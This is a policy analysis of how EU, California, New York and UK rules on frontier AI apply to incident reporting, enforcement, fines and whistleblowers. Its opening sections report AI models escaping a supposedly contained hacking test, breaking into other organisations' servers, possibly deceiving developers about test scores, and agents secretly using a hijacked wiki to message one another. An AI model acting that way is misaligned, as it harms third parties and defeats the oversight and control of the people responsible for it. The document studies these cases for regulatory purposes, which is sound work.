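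On 31 July, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that Anthropic had since disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's models, they therefore did not have to break out of anything.

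### Why California did not require a report

California concluded that the OpenAI case did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The case may not have fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the statute defines.

The loss-of-control clause comes closest to covering the intrusion, but it also requires death or bodily injury, and there was none. A model that leaves its test environment and enters another company's servers would surely count as loss of control. If the same intrusion had disabled a medical device and injured one patient, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it.

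The clause on model weights has the same injury condition, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near the size of a catastrophic risk.

The deception clause comes closer to applying because it requires no injury. OpenAI's models got past the company's controls, but breaking out of a closed environment is not necessarily deception. The clause concerns deception that defeats controls or monitoring, and a false test score defeats neither by itself, even if the models arguably meant to deceive OpenAI about it.

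The exception for tests designed to bring out deception might not have covered OpenAI's test, which was meant to measure hacking. Evidence that the models had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitoring could therefore have made the case reportable. The reporting clause is even less likely to apply to Anthropic's four cases, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them.

California may still receive some information through OpenAI's regular summaries of risks from internal use. If OpenAI reassessed those risks after the break-in, and if testing counts as internal use, the next summary should reflect the new assessment. But that summary could arrive months after the break-in and would not be public.

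### The New York bill that might have covered it

The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but it would probably have made no difference because it shares California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the injury condition.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before adopting California's text, would have treated the case differently. It would have required developers to report a critical failure of controls if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. Two models had defeated the controls around a hacking test and attacked a real company. OpenAI could have disputed how much this increased the risk of critical harm, but it would have struggled to argue that the controls had not failed. It would probably have had to report the incident within 72 hours.

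### When OpenAI told the AI Office

There is good evidence that OpenAI notified the EU. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) says that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face case to the AI Office but had filed no formal report in a later case. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also states that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

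The timing is less certain. According to TechTimes, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. If that account is right, OpenAI had told the Commission by 21 July. The account doesn't establish the exact date, or whether the first contact was a formal incident report.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. He could have learned about the break-in that way even if the AI Office had already been notified, because developers report to the office in confidence and Article 55 does not require them to report to Parliament or the public.

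His complaint is therefore stronger evidence about confidentiality than about whether OpenAI broke the rules. Judging that requires knowing when OpenAI first suspected its models. If it suspected them only when it read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. If it suspected them earlier, the deadline was earlier too.

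### Two less serious cases

Later discoveries made it harder to tell which events OpenAI considered reportable. In September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal incident report.

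OpenAI agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found this too. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Both outlets seem to rely on the same Commission statements from early September, so they may have read Regnier's confirmation differently.

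Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read "serious incident" narrowly, because the Hugging Face break-in was the gravest of its known cases. A narrow reading is at least arguable, since the Act's definition depends mainly on harm and nobody has shown that the agents stole anything from the wiki or caused measurable harm there. The Code also covers cybersecurity breaches, but has no separate category for a model that behaves in unintended ways without doing damage.

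OpenAI called the wiki case misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, and said the industry needed standards for reporting such events. In mid-September it disclosed more cases and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. Such a framework can fill a gap in the law, but OpenAI can change it without asking a regulator.

### From questions to a possible investigation

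The Commission did not yet have its full enforcement powers when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade body for small technology companies, called Europe's response "silence" (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On 31 July, two days before those powers took effect, officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

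On 14 October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. On security, the Commission wanted to know whether developers ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

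Virkkunen did not name the companies. She had described much the same topics in August, when the AI Office sent its first requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. So some of what the press reported in October may be about the earlier requests.

The follow-up questions in November dealt more directly with the incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission asked both companies:

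- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor. The first question shows that, months after the disclosures, the regulator still had to ask the companies for a count. A duty to report incidents is of little use when the developer does not notice them. Outside researchers had found two of OpenAI's cases, and Hugging Face itself had detected the July attack.

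On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet accused either company of breaking the Act.

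### Does the research exemption apply?

A formal investigation would have to address Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the model goes on the market. If the exemption covers the July test, OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what happened and did so voluntarily. Reporting would not have waived the exemption.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, that the case probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, which supports his conclusion.

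The Digital SME Alliance points out that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it and report serious incidents. If Sol was already on sale when the test ran, the exemption would not cover its part in the attack. OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model carried out most of the attack, but the Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system "indirectly" leads to.

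Another argument is that OpenAI's models affected real systems, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this limit applied to a model that escaped a supposedly contained test. The Act's definition of real-world testing, however, describes a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and OpenAI had not planned one.

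On that literal reading, though, a developer that arranged a careful trial on a partner's live systems would lose the exemption, while one whose models accidentally attacked a stranger's systems would keep it. A court might avoid this odd result by reading the limit in light of its purpose, presumably to protect people outside the laboratory. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission how it interprets the exemption.

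The Commission also has an argument that applies whether or not the break-in was reportable. OpenAI had to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of Sol as a released model, and Article 55 includes risks from a model's development. Officials could ask whether OpenAI's assessment had considered that Sol might escape during a test. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the safest basis for a case, and it fits the November questions about how the companies had changed their assessments.

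Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If an attack involved only unreleased models, the argument based on Sol would not apply. The most capable models are often unreleased, so the reporting duty could be weakest for the models whose escape would be most dangerous. Whether Anthropic's case was reportable may also depend on which of the models involved were on the EU market at the time.

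### The United Kingdom's part

No British statute on frontier AI required OpenAI or Anthropic to notify the government, and AISI had no power to demand answers as the Commission did.

Anthropic's September assessment mentions an incident, separate from its four cases, that UK government testers had reported. Officials who work directly with a model can notice a problem without waiting for the developer to find it and decide whether the law requires a report. This is an advantage over a system of filings, although it covers only the models and periods that the testers have access to.

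### Calls to change SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major developer to call for changes to it. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

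The proposal is partly wrong about the gap. Parts of SB 53 already apply before a model is released, and the law's definition of a critical safety incident does not exclude unreleased models. Adding the words "training and evaluation" would not change the July result if the injury condition stayed.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident matters more. It would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It does not require injury, so it would include the Hugging Face case. But it is narrow in other ways, as the table's comparison with present law and New York's abandoned bill shows. The table assumes that OpenAI's definition would also trigger a duty to report, and that the models involved are large enough for the laws to cover them.

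| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's definition | New York bill, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | No | Yes | Probably |
| Claude models enter outside organisations | No | Yes, if they could have compromised confidential information | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents take over a dormant wiki | No | Probably not | Arguable |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and harm nobody | No | No | Yes, if this shows an increased risk of critical harm |
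| A model escapes its controls but stays inside the company | Only if it deceives the developer and materially raises catastrophic risk | No | Yes, on the same condition as the theft |

OpenAI's definition covers the incident that embarrassed the company but leaves out several that might come before a worse one. OpenAI would not have to tell officials about a model that had escaped its controls but not yet attacked anyone, which is when officials would have the most time to act. The definition is, however, easier to apply than one based on whether an event "increased the risk" of a catastrophe, which people may argue about for weeks. A developer can tell fairly easily whether a model could have got through another company's security.

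Senator Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's original draft, which Newsom vetoed. Its main duties would have begun before training, so they would have covered models under test. Wiener has a good case that the bill would have given California more authority over what OpenAI did. It is harder to know whether those duties would have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI already had a closed test environment that it believed was secure.

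A bill in Congress would revive part of SB 1047. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, according to The Next Web. A shutdown duty helps only once someone notices that a model is misbehaving, so it would work best alongside the monitoring OpenAI proposed.

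OpenAI made its request ten days before the end of California's 2026 legislative session, which left little time for a new bill that year. The next legislature convenes on 7 December. The Department of Technology's recommendations, due by 1 January, concern which models and developers SB 53 covers. They need not address the injury condition, so legislators who want to remove it would have to propose that themselves.

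## Who enforces the rules and what violations cost

Of the three binding regimes, only the EU's lets a regulator test a frontier model, order it off the market and fine its developer without going to court first. In California and New York, an attorney general has to sue for almost every penalty, and the maximum for a first violation is $1 million.

The earlier example of the company that releases its model on 22 March 2027 shows how the three systems work. In its framework, the company promises stricter safeguards once novices complete 60% of the steps in its biological test, and it reports a score of 50%. Here, we assume that a software bug stopped the model from using its tools during that test, and that a second run, finished before the release, gave 65%. Managers hid the second result, released the model without the stricter safeguards and announced that the company had followed its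 framework. A safety engineer in San Francisco knows all of this. The company's worldwide turnover is €20 billion.

### From a tip to a fine in the EU

The engineer could report the matter to the AI Office through its online whistleblower tool. The office would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't settle.

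The European Commission's first formal power is to request information. Under the legal text on its *Article 91* page, it can demand the documents a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Here officials would ask for the results of every run of the biological test. If the company left out the second run, its answer would be incomplete, which is itself a ground for a fine.

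After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, goes further by letting officials ask for the weights, the servers that run the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Officials can also make the company switch off any logging of what they do. They could therefore rerun the biological test with the tools working, without the company seeing which questions they asked.

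The Commission can then request measures, including mitigations, restrictions on sale, withdrawal or recall, and a company that ignores a request can be fined. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not with Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. It can request mitigations for those risks only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can request that a model be restricted or withdrawn without such a finding, as long as this is "necessary and appropriate".

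A company can end the matter at this stage by offering commitments. If our company promised to add the stricter safeguards within a week, the Commission could make that promise binding and declare that there were no further grounds for action.

In an emergency, the July regulation allows the Commission to impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

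The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, may cancel, reduce or increase it.

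The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If our company corrected its report on 1 June 2027, the Commission might still be able to fine it until June 2037.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews, so a company might contest an attempt to compel one.

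### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it got them, when it sent model providers a "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the request was less simple than its title suggests. The firm had found the office very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

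Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the questions to Euractiv. On safety, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal the model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

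Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. A much larger group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming when contacted informally, while larger ones hesitated to share information. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request gets a second, and risks a fine only if it fails to answer the second. Article 101 does not spell out this two-step procedure, so it may be the Commission's choice.

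*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), a legal analysis published before the powers took effect, identified two ways the office could begin using them. It could ask all signatories of the Code to show how they were keeping their commitments, or it could wait for something to go wrong. The August requests were closer to the first approach, though on safety they were selective. In the autumn, the office turned to specific incidents and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins.

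### California's single enforcer

The engineer's tip would have a shorter route in California, because only the Attorney General can act on it. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services (OES) receives and reviews reports but cannot fine a developer, and the law does not authorise it to inspect a model or demand documents.

SB 53 does not give the Attorney General any such power either. The office would have to use its general powers of investigation, and then the ordinary exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. If it won, the court could impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Attorney General can seek a penalty only if a large developer failed to publish or send a compliant document, made a prohibited false statement, failed to report an incident, or broke its own framework.

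All four grounds apply only to *large* frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that trains a frontier model still has the short list of duties, but SB 53 sets no penalty for breaking them. The start-up might still be liable under another law. The EU treats small companies very differently, because its maximum fine cannot fall below a fixed amount, as explained below.

California concluded that the OpenAI case fell below the reporting threshold, so the summer's break-ins gave the Attorney General no grounds to sue for failure to report an incident. The Attorney General could investigate on other grounds for a long time without the public knowing, because SB 53 doesn't require investigations to be announced, and the yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers, which start in 2027, will be anonymised.

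### New York's two enforcers

New York divides the work between DIGIT, which runs the system, and the Attorney General, who goes to court over safety violations.

DIGIT's first task is to register large developers. EconoTimes reported that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that developers must register by 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, they must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement names past and current owners, and the developer must renew it early after a material change, such as a sale of the company. DIGIT can ask for further information.

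A company that doesn't pay its share of DIGIT's costs, or doesn't keep an accurate statement on file, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus what it owes and the state's fees and costs. DIGIT can impose this itself after notice and a hearing. A developer that failed to register for all of 2027 would owe $365,000 in daily penalties.

That sum is trivial for a company as large as the one in the example. But the duty is very easy to enforce, because officials only have to check whether a statement is on file, and few companies would want a public dispute over a form.

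DIGIT's power to make rules may matter more than its fines, because clearer rules make it easier for the Attorney General to prove a violation. DIGIT must publish proposed rules and take comments before adopting them.

On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will bring cases under the RAISE Act. The unit will also enforce other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the office and develop policy proposals. It can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

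Sources disagree about whether New York's Attorney General can sue over false statements about catastrophic risk. EconoTimes reports that the Attorney General can sue over these as well as over false statements about following a framework. Davis Polk finds no way to enforce the act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. On its reading, our company would be liable in New York for falsely announcing that it had followed its framework, but not for playing down what its model can do. California's SB 53 clearly covers both kinds of false statement when a large developer makes them.

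| Power | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | AI Office | General powers of the Attorney General | DIGIT for disclosure statements; otherwise the Attorney General |
| Test the model | AI Office or its experts | Not in SB 53 | None listed by Davis Polk |
| Order a model off the market | Commission | Not in SB 53 | None listed by Davis Polk |
| Impose a penalty | Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice | A court, if the Attorney General sues | A court, if the Attorney General sues; DIGIT for registration and fees |
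| Maximum | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration and fees |

### What the ceilings amount to

The EU's ceiling depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, *T*:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × *T* and €15 million.

Three percent of turnover exceeds the fixed sum of €15 million once turnover passes €500 million.

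| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | EU ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The fixed sum affects small companies most. The EU could in theory fine a start-up with €50 million in turnover almost a third of that amount for conduct that SB 53 would not penalise.

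Our company faces a maximum fine of €600 million in the EU. If we count a euro as a dollar, California would have to prove 600 separate violations, each fined at the maximum, to reach that figure. New York would have to prove 201, because the maximum there is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Article 101 applies the same 3% ceiling to companies that withhold information, such as test results, or refuse access to a model as it does to companies that break their safety duties. Christoph describes a lower EU ceiling for withholding information or refusing access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

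### How to count violations

The state ceilings apply per violation, and SB 53 does not define a violation. A lawyer for California could find four in the example:

1. releasing the model without the stricter safeguards, which broke the framework;
2. leaving the second result out of the transparency report;
3. misleading the public about the model's biological risk;
4. falsely announcing that the company had followed its framework.

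That would allow a penalty of up to $4 million. The company would reply that the second and third are the same act, since it misled the public by leaving out the result, or even that everything it did was a single violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

In New York, the same four violations could cost up to $10 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three. On Davis Polk's reading of false statements, the third would not count and the maximum would be $7 million. It is also unclear whether "subsequent" means any violation after the first or only one committed after the state has already penalised the company. Under the second meaning, a company with no earlier penalty would pay at most $1 million for each violation, as in California.

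It can also be unclear whether a late document counts as one violation or as one for each day it is late. New York's registration penalty expressly runs by the day, but SB 53 has no comparable wording for late documents, so a court would probably count a transparency report posted 30 days late as one violation. In the EU, duration affects the amount of the fine, within the ceiling.

### Why actual fines may be far below the maximum

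Under Article 101, a fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take account of commitments a company has made, including under the Code. A court would not uphold a €600 million fine against a company that had filed a late report by mistake and corrected it the next day. The hidden test result is far more serious, but the Commission might still prefer binding commitments to years of litigation.

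The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines on online platforms of up to 6% of turnover, also suggests that enforcement will start slowly. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the first duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The platforms did take compliance more seriously once they saw that the Commission was prepared to investigate. Politics may also affect enforcement, since large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump, according to Fortune.

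Penalties in California and New York could also be lower than the maximum. A court in either state would consider how severe the violation was, and the state's attorney general may settle to avoid a long trial. Federal attempts to block state AI laws could make an attorney general more cautious about bringing the first case.

### Who has the staff to check

The AI Office's power to examine source code is of little use without staff who can read it. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Forkast later reported that the office was recruiting 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, for a total of about 165. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser,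 Professor Abate, who specialises in the safety and verification of AI-enabled systems.

That is more than either state is known to have, but it may not be enough. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Recruitment is hard because, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, very few AI experts are European nationals, and many of those move to America for higher pay or prefer other European cities to Brussels.

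Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but the July regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned by testing them for developers. A strict reading would protect the evaluation's independence but leave the office with fewer experts to choose from.

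New York is starting with few staff. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that DIGIT's first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who led compliance at an AI security company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) adds that Department of Financial Services staff with cybersecurity and AI experience were already working on the law and that more full-time staff would follow. The ASSET Unit was still hiring in November. Its incoming leader, Cristy Phillips, was a special counsel in the Attorney General's Economic Justice Division.

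Gilman and Phillips have backgrounds that suit a law about documents and promises. A good compliance lawyer can tell that a framework has no section on governance or that a company missed a deadline. It takes different skills to notice that a model scored low on a biological test because it couldn't use its tools.

In California, SB 53 gives new duties to the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General but doesn't create a specialist AI office in either. The Office of Emergency Services has experience responding to fires and earthquakes. Unless the state hires or borrows technical experts, it will depend heavily on what companies and their employees tell it.

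### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

In the example, no outsider could discover the second test from the published documents. A case under any of the regimes would therefore most likely start with the engineer, so legal protection for whistleblowers is part of how the rules are enforced.

California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

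If the company fired the engineer for making the report, the engineer could sue. The engineer would have to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company would then have to prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A court could award legal fees and order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal.

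A large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. It must give the employee who raised a concern monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

The protection is narrower than the bill's sponsors first proposed. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the amendments removed contractors, so an outside tester who found the hidden result would not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late changes that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong a word for the safety engineer's protection, but it is more accurate for people outside the safety team. METR explains that California's general law protects any employee who reports a violation of a statute,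 which would include a breach of the company's framework. But SB 53 leaves a lot of dangerous conduct legal, and a product engineer who reported such conduct would not have this protection.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, so an engineer in a company's New York office would have to rely on the state's general labour law. In September 2026, the Attorney General's office publicised a portal where technology workers can send evidence, but without protection in the act itself, some may decide that the risk is too great. Illinois gives workers more protection. METR notes that the state's SB 315 copies much of California's protection and also changes Illinois's general whistleblower law in a way that may cover disclosures to the press.

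In the EU, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, and to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. Employees whose contracts fall under EU law can also enforce protections in the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. But many frontier developers have their main safety teams in California. An engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's reporting tool, but SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign regulators. The engineer would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General, even though the Attorney General, unlike the AI Office, cannot test the model.

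According to PPC Land, the AI Office also runs three reporting routes, two of which require people to give their names. One is for companies that build products on another company's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites them to complain if the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. Such a company might notice that a model behaves more dangerously than its documentation suggests, but it would have to complain about a supplier it depends on.

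### Are the state fines too small to matter?

The case against the state laws is that their penalties can be smaller than the sales a company would lose by delaying a release to comply. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover takes in about €55 million a day. If the new model is expected to raise that by 2%, each day's delay costs about €1.1 million in sales, roughly California's maximum for one violation. A two-week delay to add the promised safeguards would cost about €15 million, more than the $10 million New York could seek for all four violations. A company that considered only these figures would release the model and pay the penalties.

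Supporters of the state laws expect a lawsuit's other consequences, as well as the fine, to deter violations. A lawsuit would publicly accuse the company of, for example, hiding evidence that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. Customers might leave, staff might resign and legislators might pass a stricter law. A finding that the company had lied could also help others who sue it. Under its terms, SB 53 does not limit rights or remedies under existing law, so investors or customers with a claim under another statute would keep it.

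This argument is strong when a company is caught in a clear lie, and the false-statement provisions are the part of the state laws most likely to deter our managers. It is weaker for other violations, because a company that promised outside testing and quietly skipped it would attract much less attention. Damage to reputation also depends on what people know, and the states keep incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. Without the engineer, the public would have kept believing the 50% score.

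The EU has a similar weakness despite its larger fines. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, including the think tank The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. They also want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

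Removal from the market may deter a company more than a fine. If a fifth of our example company's turnover came from the EU, a ban on all its sales there would cost it €11 million a day and exceed the maximum fine in eight weeks. An order against one model would cost less but, unlike a fine, would stop the dangerous product from being sold. SB 53 provides no such remedy, so it would not require the company to withdraw the model even if California's Attorney General proved all four violations and won the full $4 million.

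## The United Kingdom's expectations without a statute

The UK relies on promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 and on tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), which can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It has no frontier AI law under which officials could order a dangerous model off the market, fine its developer or demand its test results.

### What companies promised in Seoul

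Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. The UK government last added to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025.

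AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* groups its promises under three outcomes: companies should manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it.

Most importantly, each company promised to define the threshold at which a severe risk from a model would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose that threshold. It may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model.

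Longterm Wiki, an online reference, shortens this to a commitment not to develop or deploy models that exceed the thresholds. That sounds stricter than the actual commitment, which lets a company release a very dangerous model once it believes its safeguards work.

Companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. That country is the United States for 11 of the 20 signatories. None has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, since Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to Google.

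The passage on testing also favours home governments. It mentions evaluations by independent experts, home governments and other bodies those governments consider appropriate. An American company could therefore meet its commitment while letting only American officials test its model. Britain co-hosted the summit, but AISI's access to unreleased models depends on separate agreements.

| Seoul promise | The Code | California and New York | Did it become law? |
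|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Full assessment before sale; lighter tests at trigger points | Whatever the company's framework promises | In the EU; indirectly in the states |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Measurable tiers for four named risks | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Seek the home government's views on thresholds, as appropriate | Say whether governments influence decisions to proceed | None | Never |
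| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot stay below the threshold | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | None, unless the framework includes it | In the EU only |
| Protect unreleased weights | Keep out insiders and a defined class of outside attacker | Describe security practices | Yes, more strictly in the EU |
| Assign responsibilities and resources | Assign four kinds of responsibility | Describe internal governance | Yes |
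| Tell the public how the company keeps its promises | Publish summaries where necessary | Publish the framework and transparency reports | Yes, most fully in the states |
| Give home governments the sensitive details | Send full documents to the AI Office | Send incident reports and internal-use summaries | In part |
| Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks | Name the evaluators and include their reports | Disclose the extent of their involvement | Yes |

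In the EU, the Seoul promise not to deploy comes fully under regulatory oversight only for companies that signed the Code. Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories have signed at least the Code's safety chapter, so a regulator can now question them about that promise. No American state has made that promise a general duty, now that New York has dropped its release ban.

### Whether the signatories kept their word

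The first real check was the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies without a framework were to publish one before the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025.

In its 2025 study, SaferAI scored the frameworks that 12 of the 20 had published. The other eight, including Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung, are not in the study, though some may have policies that SaferAI did not count. xAI had a draft ready for the summit, but its finished framework is dated 20 August 2025, six months late. Mistral AI and IBM have also signed the Code, so if either has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should receive a framework that the public may never see in full.

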